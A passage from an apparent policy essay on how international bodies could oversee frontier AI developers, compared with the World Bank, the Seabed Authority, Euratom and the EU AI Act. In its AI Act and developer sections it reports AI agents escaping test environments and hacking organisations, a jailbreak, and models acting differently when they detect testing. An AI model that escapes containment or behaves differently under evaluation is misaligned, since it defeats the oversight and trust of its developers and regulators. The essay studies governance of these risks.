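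The World Bank publishes the names of those it excludes. It sanctioned 49 firms and individuals in the year to June 2020 and 35 in the year to June 2022, and has sanctioned more than 1,000 since 1999. Since 2010, the World Bank and four other large development banks have generally enforced each other's debarments of more than a year, so a company that bribes an official on one project can lose business on several continents.

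In 2013 the bank debarred a subsidiary of SNC-Lavalin, a Canadian engineering company, and more than 100 affiliates for ten years. The case mainly concerned an alleged plan to bribe officials in Bangladesh for work on the Padma Bridge. The company accepted the debarment in a settlement. Canadian prosecutors also charged several people, but in 2017 an Ontario judge acquitted the remaining three defendants after excluding wiretap evidence. The debarment stayed in force until 2021, when the bank ended it two years early.

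The bank could act without waiting for a court, but this exposes its procedure to objections like those Yassin Kadi raised against UN sanctions. In 2016 Canada's Supreme Court refused to give the defendants access to the bank investigators' files, because treaties protect the bank's archives. The bank answers that nobody has a right to be awarded its contracts, and that a company can contest the evidence before the Sanctions Board.

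Debarment matters little to a company whose customers do not need the bank's money, as the same bridge also shows. The bank cancelled its $1.2 billion loan in 2012 because it was dissatisfied with the government's response to the allegations. Bangladesh then paid for the bridge itself and hired a Chinese company to build the main span.

### Seabed contracts and their sponsors

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, treats minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind. A company may explore for them or mine them only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members. The Authority has signed around thirty exploration contracts with companies and state bodies. Each contract lasts 15 years and can be extended. It gives the contractor the exclusive right to explore its area, and priority if it later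 applies to mine there.

Contractors report to the Authority every year and must allow its inspectors on board their ships. The Authority can fine a contractor, and it can suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations. A company can sue the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, one of the few international courts open to private parties. Either side can instead take a dispute over the contract's meaning to commercial arbitration.

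A private company also needs a sponsoring state. The sponsor must be a member of the Authority, and the company must either have the sponsor's nationality or be effectively controlled by the sponsor or its nationals. The sponsor does several of a state counterpart's jobs. It must make the rules binding in its own law, supervise the company and answer for its own failures. The contract is between the Authority and the company, but the arrangement in effect has three parties.

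In its 2011 opinion, the chamber held that a sponsor must take all reasonably appropriate measures to make the contractor comply. The sponsor is liable only if it failed to do so and the failure caused damage. Victims may therefore bear part of the loss if the sponsor took those measures but the contractor causes damage it cannot fully pay for. The chamber also held that poor countries have the same general duties as rich ones, because companies could otherwise look for "sponsoring States 'of convenience'".

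Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, had proposed asking the chamber for this opinion because it feared liabilities it could not afford. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed a contract with the Authority in July 2011. NORI is a subsidiary of a company then based in Vancouver and now called The Metals Company. Tonga sponsors another subsidiary of the same company. Both states depend on revenue from the company they supervise, and neither could easily monitor machines more than four kilometres down in the eastern Pacific.

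### The Metals Company turns to Washington

The Metals Company wants to collect potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. It needs a mining contract, but the Authority had not finished its mining regulations. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish them. The deadline passed in July 2023 without agreement, and a growing number of governments called for a pause or moratorium because so little was known about the damage to deep-sea life.

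The company announced in March 2025 that it would apply to the United States instead. The United States has never ratified the convention and has had its own seabed mining law since 1980. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits. Five days later the company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for a permit to mine about 25,000 square kilometres between Hawaii and Mexico, in areas where its other subsidiaries hold contracts with the Authority.

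The company argues that American law allows such mining and that a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that the ban on mining without the Authority's consent binds all states, including those that have not ratified the convention. China and several European governments also objected. The legal answer depends on whether the ban has become customary law and, if so, whether the United States objected early and consistently enough to be exempt.

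The Authority has more control over NORI, which did sign a contract. In July 2025 its Council asked its legal and technical experts to look into possible breaches by contractors, but the American applicant is a separate subsidiary. The Authority could try to end NORI's contract, but The Metals Company would then have less reason to cooperate with it. Nauru and Tonga remained sponsors and in 2025 signed revised agreements under which they would still benefit if the company mined with an American permit.

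In January 2026 NOAA allowed companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit in one procedure. The Metals Company immediately filed a new application for about 65,000 square kilometres, more than twice the original mining area. It did not yet have permission to mine. The company's older claim, held under NORI's contract with the Authority, was due to expire that July unless the Authority extended the contract.

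Even if The Metals Company had a permit, members of the Authority could still obstruct it through its partners. The ship that would lift the nodules belongs to Allseas, a Swiss-based company. Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals producer, invested about $85 million in The Metals Company in 2025, and a Japanese smelter has processed nodules in trials. All three countries belong to the Authority, and the convention forbids its members to recognise mineral rights acquired outside its rules. If Switzerland stopped Allseas from taking part, The Metals Company would lose the ship. But members would have to be willing to restrain their own companies, and an American permit does not oblige them to.

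The permit would also give the company weaker protection than a contract with the Authority. Under the 1980 law, it would keep other American companies out of the area, but it would not stop the Authority from offering the same area to someone else. Banks and insurers may worry about this more than about whether the mining is lawful. The company can leave the Authority's system, but it has to persuade investors to accept a title that most governments reject.

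### What gave each body its hold

Whether a company would need the body again mattered more in these cases than whether it had signed an agreement. A generic-drug maker wants new UN orders every year, and a construction company wants the next World Bank contract, so both have a reason to admit inspectors and correct faults. After Intelsat received its satellites and frequencies in 2001, ITSO had little left to withhold, and Intelsat controlled ITSO's budget. A body that would otherwise hand over everything at the start should therefore keep some continuing power, such as a licence that needs renewal, and should not depend on the company for income.

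The company must also have no other convenient source of what it wants from the body. WHO loses influence over vaccine makers if they can work from genetic sequences instead of virus samples, and the Seabed Authority's position weakened when the United States offered its own permits. IMSO is less likely to lose influence this way because ships of almost every nation must carry distress equipment, so a provider cannot escape IMSO's oversight by moving to another country. It is less obvious what AI developers would need from an international body than it is for companies that need virus samples or radio frequencies.

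All of these bodies relied on governments. States finance the UN's purchases of medicines and the World Bank's loans, and their laws require ships to carry distress equipment. An American licence helped keep Intelsat's contract in force during its bankruptcy, but the American regulator then declined to make the company pay. The Metals Company also turned to the United States, where several of the largest AI developers are based, to try to bypass the International Seabed Authority.

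## Direct European powers over companies: Euratom and the AI Act

Companies in the European Union (EU) owe duties to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, without having agreed to them, whereas the World Bank's rules bind only companies that bid for its work. The member states signed treaties that gave common institutions the power to adopt regulations, which apply in every member state without needing a national law, and to issue binding decisions to named companies. The model dates from 1952, when the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, began work with the power to fine steelmakers and mining companies.

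Unlike a contract, a regulation binds companies that never agreed to it, including those founded after its adoption, and legislators can tighten it over the industry's objections. But the Commission has no police of its own. If a company does not pay a fine, the Commission turns to the authorities of a member state, which check only that the decision is genuine before collecting the money. Member states can give the Commission only the authority they have, so its power covers only companies that operate or sell in the EU.

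### Euratom's inspectors and penalties

Six governments founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. Its treaty requires the Commission to make sure that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material from the use its holder has declared, but exempts military material. Operators do much of the work by describing their plants to the Commission, recording every batch of uranium, thorium or plutonium that enters or leaves, and keeping the operating data behind those records. Under the regulation in force in 1990, they also had to notify the Commission of most exports at least eight working days before preparing the material for shipment.

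Commission inspectors check the accounts on site. Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives them access at all times to the places, records and people involved with nuclear material. The Commission consults a country's government before an inspector's first assignment there, and national officials may accompany inspectors, as they may on IAEA inspections. If an operator refuses access, the IAEA would take the matter to the government, whereas the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order. The president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

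Article 83 lists four penalties in order of severity. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw benefits such as financial or technical assistance, place the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. The last penalty is legally simpler than it sounds because the treaty gives Euratom ownership of enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, and gives companies only a right to use them.

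### Uranium in the empty containers

The Commission used the third penalty in 1990 against Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-western Germany. The *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) reports that on 8 May workers removed one box of uranium pellets from a pallet of containers, left the pallet outside near the empty containers and forgot about it. Three boxes, weighing about 147 kilograms together, were still in the containers. Three days later another employee loaded the pallet onto a lorry while preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers. The employee in charge saw labels warning of radioactive material, assumed the containers were empty because of where they stood, and replaced the labels. The uranium went by lorry to Luxembourg, by cargo plane to Seattle and by road to ANF's parent company in Richland, Washington. A routine radiation check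 there detected it on 15 May, and ANF told the Commission the next day.

The seals showed that nobody had removed any uranium, and the Commission accepted that ANF had been negligent rather than dishonest. But ANF had given no notice of the export and had kept false stock records, so the Commission could not have known that the material was gone. The uranium was only slightly enriched, but the Commission considered that someone could very easily enrich it further. It ruled out a warning as too mild for such a serious breach and imposed administration for the full four months.

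The administrators could read every document, enter every office and give any instruction to managers or staff, but only on matters connected with nuclear safeguards. They were to correct ANF's internal rules and see that staff followed them, while the company went on making fuel. Article 83 requires the Commission to get the agreement of the state with jurisdiction over the company when it chooses administrators, so a government that wanted to protect its company could hold up the appointment. The German government agreed in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission (1990).

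ANF sued in October. An appeal suspends an Article 83 penalty unless the Court decides otherwise, so in November the Commission asked the Court to order immediate enforcement. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) records ANF's arguments that it had already introduced new checks and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. ANF also said that it had received more than 350 uranium consignments from Richland since 1979 and had always returned the containers without a similar mistake. But it did not object to the administrators staying until the end of their term. The judges noted that ANF had learned of the missing uranium only from others, and on 7 December they ordered immediate enforcement, with two weeks of the administration left. If ANF had insisted on the suspension, it could have avoided about half of the penalty.

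In *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993), the Court of Justice considered two objections: that the Commission could punish only an ongoing infringement, and that the penalty was disproportionate. The Court dismissed the action two years after the administrators had left.

In later cases the Commission chose milder measures. In 2004 it ordered the British government to produce a plan for an old storage pond at Sellafield whose contents inspectors could not verify. The European Commission (2006) then gave the company that ran the site, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, a formal warning about its nuclear accounting. The Commission could put pressure on either the government or the company, depending on who could fix the problem.

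### The AI Act's powers over models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect in August 2025. The Commission gained on 2 August 2026 the power to enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The Act places these duties on the provider, wherever it is based. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* says that Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations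 poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider must notify the Commission while still developing the model.

A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years, hands them to the AI Office on request and can receive the office's letters on the provider's behalf. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives European officials a known contact, which Australia lacked when OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox, but the provider is liable for any fines for breaches.

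The Commission has four main powers over these providers:

| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | To check whether a provider complies |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if needed | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
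| Corrective measures | Require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU | If necessary to secure compliance or deal with a serious risk |
| Fine | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For a deliberate or negligent breach, including a refusal to cooperate |

The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, lets a company see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings. Yassin Kadi had neither protection when the UN froze his money. The company can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

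The Commission can demand access to a model under the AI Act, but it cannot enter the laboratory training one, as it could under its stronger Euratom powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, such as those built by the developer of the underlying model. Inspectors would still need American consent to enter an office in San Francisco. The Act also has no equivalent of ANF's administrators, who could rewrite a company's safety procedures from inside.

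### The first requests to developers

OpenAI and Anthropic approached the Commission before it could compel them to. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

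The first formal step came in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One set required developers of some of the most advanced models to explain their security, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models after release. The other required more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data to supply them and explain how they complied with copyright law.

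In September the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself. It was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. On 9 October the AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

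The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that they had gone out on Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. It received answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

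On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined a company or restricted a model.

American developers have mostly cooperated so far, to different degrees. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how providers can comply with the Act. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the first requests, but did not say how the Chinese answers compared with the American ones.

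She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. Developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ANF had not noticed its loss either, but uranium can be weighed, and a full count of ANF's stock that summer differed from its books by only about 0.1 per cent. A regulator has no similar way to find out how many of a developer's agents have gone somewhere they should not.

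### Staying out of the market

A developer can avoid the Act's duties for a model by not offering it in the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from Europe a model that could process images, because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its complaint mainly concerned data protection law, but a company could respond to the AI Act in the same way. Critics of the Act argue that when companies withhold models, Europeans lose useful technology and European firms fall behind. Virkkunen seems willing to accept some of this loss. She told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

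Most large developers will probably accept the EU's rules rather than leave and lose hundreds of millions of potential users. If a company did leave, the Commission could find it hard to collect a fine, because American courts do not normally enforce foreign penalties. Many Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download. The Commission can order a recall of such a model, but copies stay on users' computers.

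Market restriction also would not prevent some of the harm that worries the Commission. Taking a model off sale in Europe protects European customers from a faulty product, but an agent in a Californian test environment can break into a European server even if its model is not sold in Europe.

### Models still under test

The July break-ins happened during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the break-ins are therefore outside the Commission's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. This is a generous reading, because the Act defines making a model available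 as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone there.

Bloomberg's sources suggested a different argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument has more support in the Act, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the development of their models as well as from their sale or use. The companies could reply that Article 55 applies to a model only once it is on the market. If the Commission opens proceedings, the EU's courts may have to decide.

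The Commission would have an even weaker case against a developer that kept a model for its own use. The Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model to build the models it sells might not qualify for this exemption, because that work could be essential to its products. But the AI Office would first have to find out about the model. Under Euratom, by contrast, a plant has to account for uranium as soon as it arrives, whether or not the plant ever sells fuel.

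### Retaliation by the home state

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could increase tension with Washington. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from entering the United States because he had championed the EU's rules for online platforms.

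The Commission maintains that EU laws apply to every company in the EU market, wherever it comes from. The information requests fit that claim, since they also went to European and Asian companies. American pressure has not stopped the EU from enforcing its other technology laws. In July 2026, according to etailment, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under its competition rules for large online platforms. It is harder to tell whether pressure has delayed cases or reduced fines, because the Commission does not announce the cases it decides not to bring.

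Retaliation is expensive for both sides because they trade with each other, but the Commission also needs the American government's help to do anything in California. In 1990 Germany took two weeks to approve the administrators for ANF. Germany had signed the Euratom Treaty, which obliged it to help enforce the penalty. The United States has no such duty under the AI Act.

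## How frontier developers differ from factions and from other companies

The US government has far more power over developers in California than the European Commission has, and no government had comparable authority over Somalia's factions. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from them. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but complied and switched both models off for every customer worldwide.

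Developers differ in nine main ways from armed factions and from the companies that international bodies already oversee. Some of these differences would help an international body obtain and carry out a mandate, and others would hinder it.

### What a home state can do to its developers

The American government acted because of a jailbreak, a method of getting a model past its safeguards. It said a trusted partner had found one in Fable 5, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known American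 use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later.

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed a much softer executive order. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), it asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and lets officials help choose those partners. Developers may refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the order authorises no compulsory licensing or approval, although an early draft would have made the vetting compulsory.

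In practice, the government has come close to approving models anyway. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. The same month, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a few partners, but warned that this should not become normal. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) suggests that companies with federal contracts may have little choice but to join the reviews.

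The Department of Defense put more lasting pressure on Anthropic, in a dispute over how the armed forces may use Claude. In September 2025 the department insisted on "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, eight months after signing a $200 million contract with Anthropic, the department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The label had been associated with foreign adversaries, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

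Because the department had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that the department could reasonably fear the company would use them to block military work (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the administration opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three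 major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The American government is powerful but has to answer to its courts. If Congress required developers to admit international inspectors, the developers could challenge the law in court. The United States has already dealt with this problem in its 1998 law on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets OPCW inspectors into private chemical plants but requires American officials to get a warrant from a judge if the owner refuses consent.

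China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that its campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2023 reduced their share value by trillions of dollars. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen AI models, split into six units. Chesterman calls this the only successful break-up of technology companies so far, although the units stayed under one parent company.

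A mandate is much easier to carry out once the developer's home state has accepted it, because a developer cannot ignore its own government the way a faction can. But a home state that objects can use its power over the developer to obstruct the international body. For example, the US government could probably use export law to stop even a willing developer from admitting inspectors, by treating the act of showing a controlled model to a foreign inspector as an export.

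### The veto of the United States and China

No permanent member of the Security Council had a strong reason to protect the Somali factions, and Belgium, the home state of Union Minière, had no veto. The United States and China, however, can each veto a binding measure against their own developers. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on proposals for peaceful settlement, but not on orders under Chapter VII.

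Other governments have ways around a veto, but none of them binds the developer's home state. The Security Council can put AI on its agenda and invite chief executives to speak, because vetoes don't apply to procedural decisions. Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it, so the country that cast the veto faces criticism there.

The veto could help preserve a mandate that Washington and Beijing had already accepted. If the United States voted for a mandate with no end date, like the one for Kosovo, a later president could not cancel it alone. But that president could stop admitting the inspectors, and an operation can do little in a country whose government wants it to leave, as happened in Mali.

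### Who decides from day to day

Governments leave most decisions about developing AI to the companies. No law required Anthropic to restrict its Mythos model, but in April 2026 it gave an early version to only about 50 organisations because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. By June it was expanding the group to 200.

OpenAI has made similar decisions about training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it imposed a two-week pause on some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September another incident led it to pause further work on its most capable models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI itself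 decided what to stop, and said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A developer that can do this could also keep a promise to an international body. Its managers control the servers, the passwords and the payroll, whereas Aidid could not control many of the gunmen in Mogadishu. In this respect a developer resembles the drug makers and construction companies that WHO and the World Bank deal with, and a mandate over it is easier than one over a faction.

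Still, the person who signs an agreement for a developer may not stay in charge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Within days almost all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was back and most of the board had gone. Managers also have less control over AI agents than over employees, as the Medicare breach showed. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's pauses from OpenAI, so they had to rely on its account of what had stopped.

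### Whether developers are becoming sovereigns

These events bear on an argument about whether technology companies are taking over the role of states. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman compares them with the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. He concedes that today's companies may have less economic or military power, but says their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked in 2022. Most governments outside the European Union have avoided new laws for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. When governments have turned to existing laws, Chesterman says, the companies' lawyers have completely outmatched theirs. He doubts that the UN can fill the gap, because international organisations are suited to states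 and often oppose letting companies take part directly.

In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays on technology billionaires, Alina Utrata argues that a company can now put pressure on a government without lobbying, because it can switch off computer systems that the government needs. Her main example is Elon Musk's decision in 2022 to deny Ukrainian forces the use of his Starlink satellites for a planned counteroffensive. She also notes that Amazon claimed in 2020 to provide cloud computing to more than 6,000 government agencies.

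In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, the law professor Kristina Daugirdas argues that states are still in charge. She accepts that private organisations have gained influence. About 56 per cent of international organisations gave them some form of access in 1990, and more than 90 per cent did two decades later. But she argues that states grant this access and can take it back. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was giving WHO more money than any country except the United States, and developing countries then led a campaign for rules on how WHO deals with private donors and companies. She also cites China's crackdown and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who said that Anthropic does not get to "make the rules".

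Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, two contributors to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, partly agree with her. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China has made technology companies more dependent on their governments. Apple, for example, moved part of its supply chain from China to India and Vietnam, and the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving production to the United States.

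Daugirdas seems to be right about open conflict. Anthropic thought the June directive was mistaken but still turned off its best models. Even the East India Company lost in the end. Chesterman himself recounts that in 1858 the British Parliament transferred the company's territories and armies to the Crown, and he thinks it conceivable that states will one day take over AI companies in the same way.

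But a government that can overrule a company does not necessarily make the company's decisions. American officials relied on another company to tell them about the jailbreak in Fable 5, and OpenAI chose which of its training runs to stop. *Silicon Sovereigns* is more convincing about who makes these daily choices than about sovereignty. An international body would find that the American and Chinese governments have legal authority over developers, but that the companies hold most of the information it needs.

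### Chips, electricity, money and customers

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Developers also need huge amounts of electricity, investors willing to finance years of losses, and customers in many countries.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, so it has some power over developers outside its own territory too. Its export policy has been unstable. According to Chesterman, the Biden administration extended export controls in January 2025 to the unpublished weights of some advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but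 kept and adapted the chip controls.

An international body supplies nothing that developers depend on, so an AI inspectorate would have to persuade governments to bar chip makers from selling to developers that refuse inspection. With those governments' help, a mandate over developers might be easier to enforce than most of the contracts that WHO or ITSO has signed. The Netherlands or Taiwan could try this without the developers' home states, but ASML's machines contain American technology and Taiwan relies on American weapons, so neither is likely to defy Washington.

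Dependence also makes it hard for a developer to leave. The Metals Company could switch from Nauru to the United States because its ships and machines can work under any flag. A Californian developer that moved abroad would still need chips that the American government controls.

Governments also depend on developers. Chesterman observes that large parts of the economy now rely on the success of AI companies. A home state may therefore hesitate to accept a mandate that could slow these companies down.

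### Competition between developers

During the June shutdown, in which Anthropic had no choice, venture capitalists warned that the American government was giving Chinese rivals time to catch up. A developer that chose to pause alone for safety could similarly lose customers, staff and investors, without being sure that its pause had made anyone safer.

Militia leaders faced a more dangerous version of this problem, because the others could attack whoever disarmed first. The Somali factions therefore agreed in 1993 to disarm at the same time. Construction companies bidding for World Bank projects are better off, since every bidder has to accept the same rules and honest bidders lose nothing by accepting them.

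An international body would therefore find it hard to win strict promises from developers one at a time, but some developers might welcome a rule that applied to all of them. OpenAI called in June for compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, and several chief executives supported slowing development in their declarations that September. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that commercial motives also play a part, because compulsory tests would favour large companies and could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A common rule from governments would also spare developers the antitrust risk of agreeing among themselves to hold back products.

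### What an inspector could observe

A plant can discover that uranium is missing by checking its stock. A trained model is a set of files, so an employee could copy it and leave the original on the company's servers, where a check would find nothing missing. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte drive, which the employee could carry out in a pocket.

Training is more visible, because inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and read its electricity meter. But to learn whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, they would have to study the developer's own logs. A WHO factory inspector also relies on company records, but can compare them with the drugs coming off the production line.

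Some tests of a model would be easier to arrange than a factory visit, because an international tester could run them over the internet without needing a visa or a ceasefire. However, she would have to know that the model existed and that the company had connected her to the version it actually used. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output during safety tests sometimes included comments that someone seemed to be testing it.

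These difficulties make verification harder for AI than for uranium or medicines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept the outputs of AI systems without verifiable evidence. Developers currently produce most of that evidence.

### Newcomers and open-weight models

New developers can catch up quickly, and no existing contract would cover them. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it had one of the leading models within about two years. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that also started in 2023, publishes its models' weights for anyone to download.

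Open-weight models do not lag far behind the best models. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months. The Decoder wrote in June 2026 that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were slightly behind the American ones, while IBTimes UK described Chinese open-source software as matching top American systems at a fraction of the cost. These estimates depend heavily on the tasks used to compare the models.

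If the lag is only a few months, a mandate that covered only the leading American companies would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long. This makes a lasting mandate harder than one over seabed miners, which cannot start work without a ship that others can see. But newcomers still need chips and money, so inspectors who watched the chip trade could notice a new developer before it had a model. If inspectors found that a closed model could plan a serious cyberattack, the lag would also give governments a few months to repair their defences before anyone could download a similar model.

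### Who has the expertise

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and trained many of the physicists before they founded the IAEA, so the agency could recruit people who understood what they were inspecting. AI expertise has instead moved into industry. In an earlier essay for Just Security, Chesterman noted that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States going into industry had risen from about 20 per cent to around 70 per cent over two decades. In 2021 the American government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

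Some governments have begun to build their own expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let an American government centre test their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later did the same. The National Security Agency is setting the level of hacking ability at which a model qualifies for review under the June order.

An international body could not easily borrow this expertise. The American benchmark is classified, and the White House had not published its testing framework a month after completing it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The body could hire people from the companies, but they might hope to return later. Inspecting developers is therefore harder than inspecting power stations, at least until the body has trained its own people.

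### How long a mandate takes

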